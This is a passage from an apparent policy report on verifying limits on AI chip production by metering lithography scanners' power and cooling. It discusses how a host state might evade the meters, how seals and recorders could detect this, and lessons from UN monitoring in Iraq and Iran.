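For EUV, the host's most credible way to evade metering is a separate power feed for the drive laser, built into the fab before the treaty began. The feed would need to carry at least 600 amperes. To keep the heat balance from revealing it, the laser would also need its own pair of 10-centimetre cooling pipes, and all of this would have to be hidden within a few metres of a machine that inspectors examine closely. A state that planned ahead might manage this at one or two machines, but doing it across a whole fleet, or adding it later under cameras, seems unlikely to work for long. A second feed for the whole machine is less credible, and moving the machine is hardly credible if anyone checks that it is there.

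A host could quite plausibly hide a small feed for an immersion scanner's excimer laser and stages. It would need a 2-centimetre cable or a wheeled battery, and a way to remove 27 kilowatts of heat. If the heat balance on a 125-kilowatt machine is accurate to 5 per cent, its error is about 6 kilowatts, so inspectors would notice an extra 27 kilowatts of heat in the metered water. They might not notice 9 kilowatts, the low estimate for the hidden load, and they would miss either amount if the host cooled the laser through a separate, unmetered hose.

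A host could gain a lot by secretly running a scanner for one hour a day. At 310 wafers an hour, that adds up to about 113,000 passes a year. Assuming, as before, that each wafer needs 60 immersion passes and yields 31 working Ascend 950 chips, that would be enough for about 58,000 chips, if the host could also hide the rest of production.

Inspectors can more easily rule out a hidden supply when an immersion scanner is supposed to stay off completely, because the host would have to hide the machine's whole load, which takes a much thicker cable and more cooling. Inspectors could also have the host remove the scanner's power cables and leave the bare terminals under seal, so that the host would have to break the seal to connect any supply, however small. A scanner that is allowed to idle has to stay connected, and electricity and water meters alone probably can't rule out a small hidden supply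 to it.

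## What would make the meters trustworthy and acceptable to the host?

Inspectors can make it hard for a host to alter a meter secretly, but they can't stop the host from openly switching it off. In Iraq and Iran, international monitoring of industrial sites broke down mainly because each government stopped cooperating. Scanner meters would therefore need both good seals and terms that a chipmaker can accept for years.

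### From the cable to the inspector

A reading passes through several pieces of equipment before inspectors see it, and a host could interfere with any of them. Current sensors around the scanner's power cables send a signal along wires to a meter in an enclosure. A recorder stores the readings, and a transmitter sends them off site.

| Part | What a host could do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
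| Current sensor | Swap it for one with a different ratio, or route a cable around it | A seal on the sensor, or a check with a portable meter |
| Signal wires | Divert some of the current, or feed in a false signal | Sealed conduit, or a second meter |
| Enclosure | Open it to reach the electronics | A seal on the lid, and surfaces that show repairs |
| Recorder | Change its software, clock or stored readings | Software checks, and a digital signature on each reading |
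| Transmitter | Block messages, or send old ones again | Signed and numbered messages |

Digital signatures protect a reading only after the meter has made it. Suppose the meter is configured for a sensor that turns 1,500 amperes into 5, and the host fits one that turns 2,000 amperes into 5. Every reading will be 25 per cent too low, so a scanner drawing 900 kilowatts will appear to draw 675, and the signatures will all be valid. Inspectors should therefore seal the sensor too, and put the meter close to it so that there is less wire to protect.

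A seal shows that somebody has opened something, but doesn't keep them out. The IAEA's traditional seal is a pair of small metal caps that snap together over the ends of a wire loop. IAEA staff record the random marks inside each seal before issuing it, and check them against that record when an inspector brings the seal back to Vienna. Another type uses a loop of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, which gives each seal its own pattern of light that inspectors can photograph on the spot. An electronic type sends light around a fibre loop and logs the time whenever the loop opens.

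An electronic seal would suit a scanner best. If inspectors visit every three months and find a broken wire seal, they know only that somebody opened it at some point in the last 2,200 hours or so. An electronic seal would record the time of the opening, which they could compare with the load trace.

However, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent years testing commercial and government seals and reported that they could defeat every type they tried, usually within minutes and with simple tools. Inspectors also have to check the rest of the box, because a host could drill through the back and fill the hole. Tamper-indicating enclosures have surfaces, such as anodised aluminium, that are hard to repair invisibly. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming (paying people to try to defeat a system) before states rely on devices for monitoring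 AI chips. Scanner meters should go through both too.

### Calibration, spares and repairs

Inspectors could check a meter in place by clamping a calibrated portable one around the same cables for a few hours, first while the scanner is in sleep mode and then while it exposes wafers. If the readings differ, inspectors could swap the fixed meter for a spare and take it to a laboratory. A good design would allow the clamp-on check without breaking a seal.

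Spare meters should be on site, since flying one in could leave a gap of several days in the readings. The spares would spend months in the host's building, so they need their own sealed cabinet. If a meter fails at night, the host's staff could install a spare on camera, and inspectors could treat its readings as provisional until they have checked it.

The host also has to trust the meter, which could contain a hidden microphone or radio. Inspectors could bring ten identical meters and let the host choose some at random to take apart. If one of the ten contained a radio and the host dismantled five, the host would have a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors shouldn't install the dismantled meters, because the host could have altered them.

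The host and inspectors could also share a sensor but keep separate recorders. If the records differ, someone has altered one or a recorder has failed. Sharing a sensor saves space, but a faulty or altered sensor would make both records wrong in the same way.

Some seals will break for ordinary reasons. Reid and colleagues note that the IAEA can't seal some openings in research reactors because operators use them too often. A scanner's cabinets pose the same problem, since engineers open them for repairs. Sealing only the meters and cable connections would be better, because engineers rarely need to touch them. The host could give notice of planned work on those parts so that inspectors could attend. In an emergency, anyone should be free to break a seal immediately, and the agreement shouldn't punish a host for that alone. The host would then keep the light source off until inspectors had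 replaced the seal, or accept that the unsealed hours count as production.

### What a gap in the record means

Even a fairly reliable meter could miss serious cheating. A meter that works 99 per cent of the time loses about 88 hours of data a year, and an EUV scanner takes 87 hours to expose a secret run of 1,000 wafers. Two meters that each fail 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, would be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. But a host can make both fail together, for example by cutting their shared power supply, so each needs its own battery.

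The agreement should therefore define how to treat a gap in the readings. Under a cap on running hours, inspectors could count every missing hour as production at full speed, which would give the host good reason to look after the meters. If the inspectors' own equipment caused the gap and a second meter kept working, the second meter's readings could fill it. A scanner that is supposed to be off has no permitted hours from which to deduct the missing ones, so a gap should lead to a prompt visit and a check of the cooling-water record.

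A host might also refuse to let inspectors fix the meter. Baker and colleagues point out that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a violation in itself. Without such a rule, a host could argue for months about whether a missing record proves anything.

### Sensors on factory machines in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to check that Iraqi factories with legitimate uses weren't making banned missiles or chemical and biological weapons. It could visit any site without notice and install remote-controlled monitoring equipment (Tucker 1996, *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*). No chipmaking country is likely to accept such terms voluntarily. Even Iraq, which had lost a war, didn't accept the monitoring plan until November 1993, two years after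 the Security Council approved it.

Once Iraq agreed, the work went quickly. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1994), one team installed more than 50 cameras at missile-related sites in July 1994 to monitor equipment such as propellant mixers and engine test stands. Each system had a recorder at the site and another at a monitoring centre in Baghdad, so the record could survive a broken radio link. The Iraqi government renovated the centre's building and helped put up its communications mast, and UNSCOM then carried out a security review.

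UNSCOM also planned to install flow meters at chemical plants. By the following April, it had fitted 30 cameras and 15 air samplers at chemical sites, but the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) says only that flow meters "may" follow. There seems to be no public record of whether inspectors ever fitted them, or of any electricity meters on the machines.

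Electricity could have been a useful clue. Before the war, Iraq built a uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya with no visible power supply, which helped persuade Western analysts that the site wasn't important. Tucker reports that inspectors later found a 30-kilovolt underground cable connecting the plant to a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away.

The monitoring seems to have worked while it lasted. UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, concludes in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that Iraq halted some secret missile projects once monitoring was fully running, and worked on banned missiles again only between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were gone. UNMOVIC was assessing its own field, though it also cites interviews with senior Iraqis who called the inspections a deterrent.

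The UN's monitoring devices in Iraq depended on people who could respond to what they detected. The Christian Science Monitor's *How UN 'Inspects' An Iraq Site* reports that Iraq, under threat of American attack, blocked the view of some cameras and moved equipment, saying it was protecting the equipment. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) reports that the cameras came with sensors to detect tampering, but Iraq had refused to let inspectors in since 1998. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), a paper from the US Sandia National Laboratories, had already concluded that such systems can't replace visits by trained inspectors.

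Iraq had its own reasons for distrust. UNMOVIC acknowledges a strong perception that the United States had too much influence over UNSCOM, and Iraq suspected that inspectors were gathering intelligence for hostile purposes. The source of the monitoring equipment probably added to this distrust. *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* (1996) describes how Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, delivered the first two video systems within two weeks of a request. That schedule left little chance to consider suppliers from other countries. States that want scanner meters should agree on the design and suppliers well before they need the meters.

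### Losing the record in Iran

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal allowed the IAEA to inspect daily and to use seals, cameras and sensors. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reports that Iran followed the deal's rules on access, centrifuges and uranium stocks until mid-2019, about a year after the United States withdrew.

Iran then dismantled the monitoring in stages, without needing to defeat a seal. From February 2021 it let IAEA cameras keep recording but withheld the recordings. In June 2022 it had 27 cameras removed, along with a flow meter and an instrument that continuously measured uranium enrichment.

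Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran hasn't let inspectors into the affected sites since. The IAEA's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Four Western governments told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that the agency had been without "continuity of knowledge", or an unbroken record, of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

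Putting the equipment back wouldn't restore the missing record, and neither would putting a meter back on a scanner. In 30 days without a meter, an NXE:3800E running nonstop at its rated speed could make about 166,000 wafer passes. At 20 passes and 15 finished B200s per wafer, that is enough for roughly 124,000 chips, if the host can do the rest of the manufacturing. A new meter would show what the scanner did from then on, but inspectors would have to look for those chips some other way.

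A meter that the host can remove still has some value, because its removal is a clear warning. Other states would know within minutes that the data had stopped. Whether they could act would depend on politics. In UNMOVIC's experience, inspectors rely on the host's cooperation even with a united Security Council and military pressure behind them.

### What the host would give away

The Associated Press also reports that Iran complained to the IAEA about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. A chipmaker would have similar worries for commercial reasons. A load trace shows how many hours a scanner runs and when it stops for long repairs. The hours reveal the most it could have produced. A customer who knew that a fab's scanners were idle a third of the time could demand lower prices, and an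 investor could trade on the information before the company published its results.

In his review of nuclear treaties, Baker finds that negotiators also faced pressure to protect commercial secrets and industrial competitiveness. States still accepted intrusive inspections, so secrecy doesn't have to prevent an agreement. But inspectors should collect no more than they need, and several methods can limit what they receive.

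| What inspectors receive | What stays private | What inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly averages | Batches and short stops | Most short runs |
| Daily totals | Timing within the day | Most checks against the log |
| The full trace, three months late | Current output | Early warning |
| One daily report of whether the load stayed below a ceiling | The exact load | Changes below the ceiling |
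| Alarms, with the full trace sealed on site | Nearly everything until somebody opens it | The trace, if the host withholds it |

Longer time steps protect less than they might seem to. If an EUV scanner is always either asleep or running its laser, inspectors can calculate its running time from one number a day:

hours with laser on = (day's energy − 24 × sleep load) ÷ (laser-on load − sleep load)

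If a scanner's two loads are 500 and 900 kilowatts, a daily total of 15,600 kilowatt-hours means it spent nine hours at the higher load. The total hides the host's batches but reveals how busy the machine is, which is probably the bigger secret. It also makes the inspectors' estimate less accurate. If both loads are 15 kilowatts higher than expected that day, the estimate is off by almost an hour, or about 200 wafer passes. If the laser draws 270 kilowatts more in production than when waiting, each hour of production looks like 1.7 hours.

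Delaying inspectors' access to the trace may be a better compromise. The trace loses most of its commercial value once a company has published its quarterly results. Advanced wafers typically take around three months to finish, so inspectors might still discover a secret run at about the time the chips left the fab. By then, though, the host could have removed a hidden cable or battery.

On-or-off reports suit a scanner that is supposed to stay off, because its load trace contains no production to reveal. They are weaker for a scanner in sleep mode. If the sleep load is 500 kilowatts and the ceiling is 700, the load could rise by 200 kilowatts without changing the report, whereas the full trace would show inspectors a 40 per cent increase. Inspectors who had only the reports also could not recheck old data if they found they had set the ceiling badly.

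Keeping the full trace on site would solve that problem. A year of readings taken once a second, at eight bytes each, needs only about 250 megabytes of storage. The data also couldn't leak from the inspectorate's offices, which is a real risk, as Tucker reports that Iraq bugged inspectors' rooms and placed a spy among UNSCOM's interpreters. But a host that has something to hide may never hand over the trace, a weakness shown by Iran's treatment of the camera recordings.

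Alarms alone would also leave inspectors dependent on the alarm software. Inspectors could instead open the records for a few days chosen at random after the recorder has locked the data. If a host spread a secret run over twenty days and inspectors opened thirty days a year, they would have about an 80 per cent chance of opening at least one of those twenty days, while seeing only 8 per cent of the trace. Combined with a monthly total of laser-on hours, these random checks seem a reasonable compromise for a cap. The agreement would have to treat a refusal to open a chosen day like any other gap in the record.

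### Fitting meters to a working scanner

Installing accurate meters may require the host to stop the scanner. Electricians usually disconnect a cable to fit a solid-ring current sensor, and plumbers have to cut a pipe to fit an in-line flow meter. An eight-hour stop could prevent up to 1,840 wafer passes on an NXE:3800E. But inspectors could do much of the work while the scanner is already down for planned maintenance.

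The fab's safety staff would also have legitimate concerns. Some current sensors can produce dangerous voltages if a worker disconnects their output wires while the cable is live, and a badly fitted flow meter could leak onto electrical equipment. Each type of meter would need safety approval, preferably once for each scanner model so that fabs don't have to repeat the process.

ASML would probably have to consent as well. Its engineers maintain the machines, and a host won't want to endanger its service contract by modifying the power supply. ASML could approve mounting points on existing scanners and build them into new ones. It could also supply the meters, but then both sides would have to trust a company subject to Dutch law and to pressure from other governments.

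Non-contact sensors can measure electricity and cooling water without cutting into the cable or pipe. A split current sensor closes around the insulated cable, and a clamp-on flow meter attaches to the outside of the pipe. UNMOVIC's *Twenty-eighth quarterly report* (2007) suggests judging a sensor by how hard it is to install, whether it interferes with the machine, how reliable it is and how easily somebody could compromise it. Clamp-on sensors are easy to install and hardly interfere with the machine, but the host could move them within seconds, so they need a sealed cover.

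Clamp-on sensors are also less accurate. If the electricity measurement were wrong by 2 per cent and the heat measurement by 5 per cent, the likely error in an EUV scanner's heat balance would rise from about 41 kilowatts to 57. A hidden 400-kilowatt supply would still be seven times the error. The lost accuracy would matter more on an immersion scanner, where inspectors may be looking for only 9 kilowatts.

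UNMOVIC was also investigating vibration and sound sensors that could "fingerprint" what a machine was doing. On an EUV scanner, a vibration sensor might detect the stages moving, which could distinguish production from idling even if both draw the same power. The sensor would have to sit outside the most sensitive parts of the machine, and the host might object that it revealed the timing of individual fields. Nobody seems to have published a test of this approach.

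Baker observes that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems all followed weaker ones. Inspectors could similarly start with clamp-on sensors soon after an agreement, then fit permanent meters at each scanner's next long maintenance stop.
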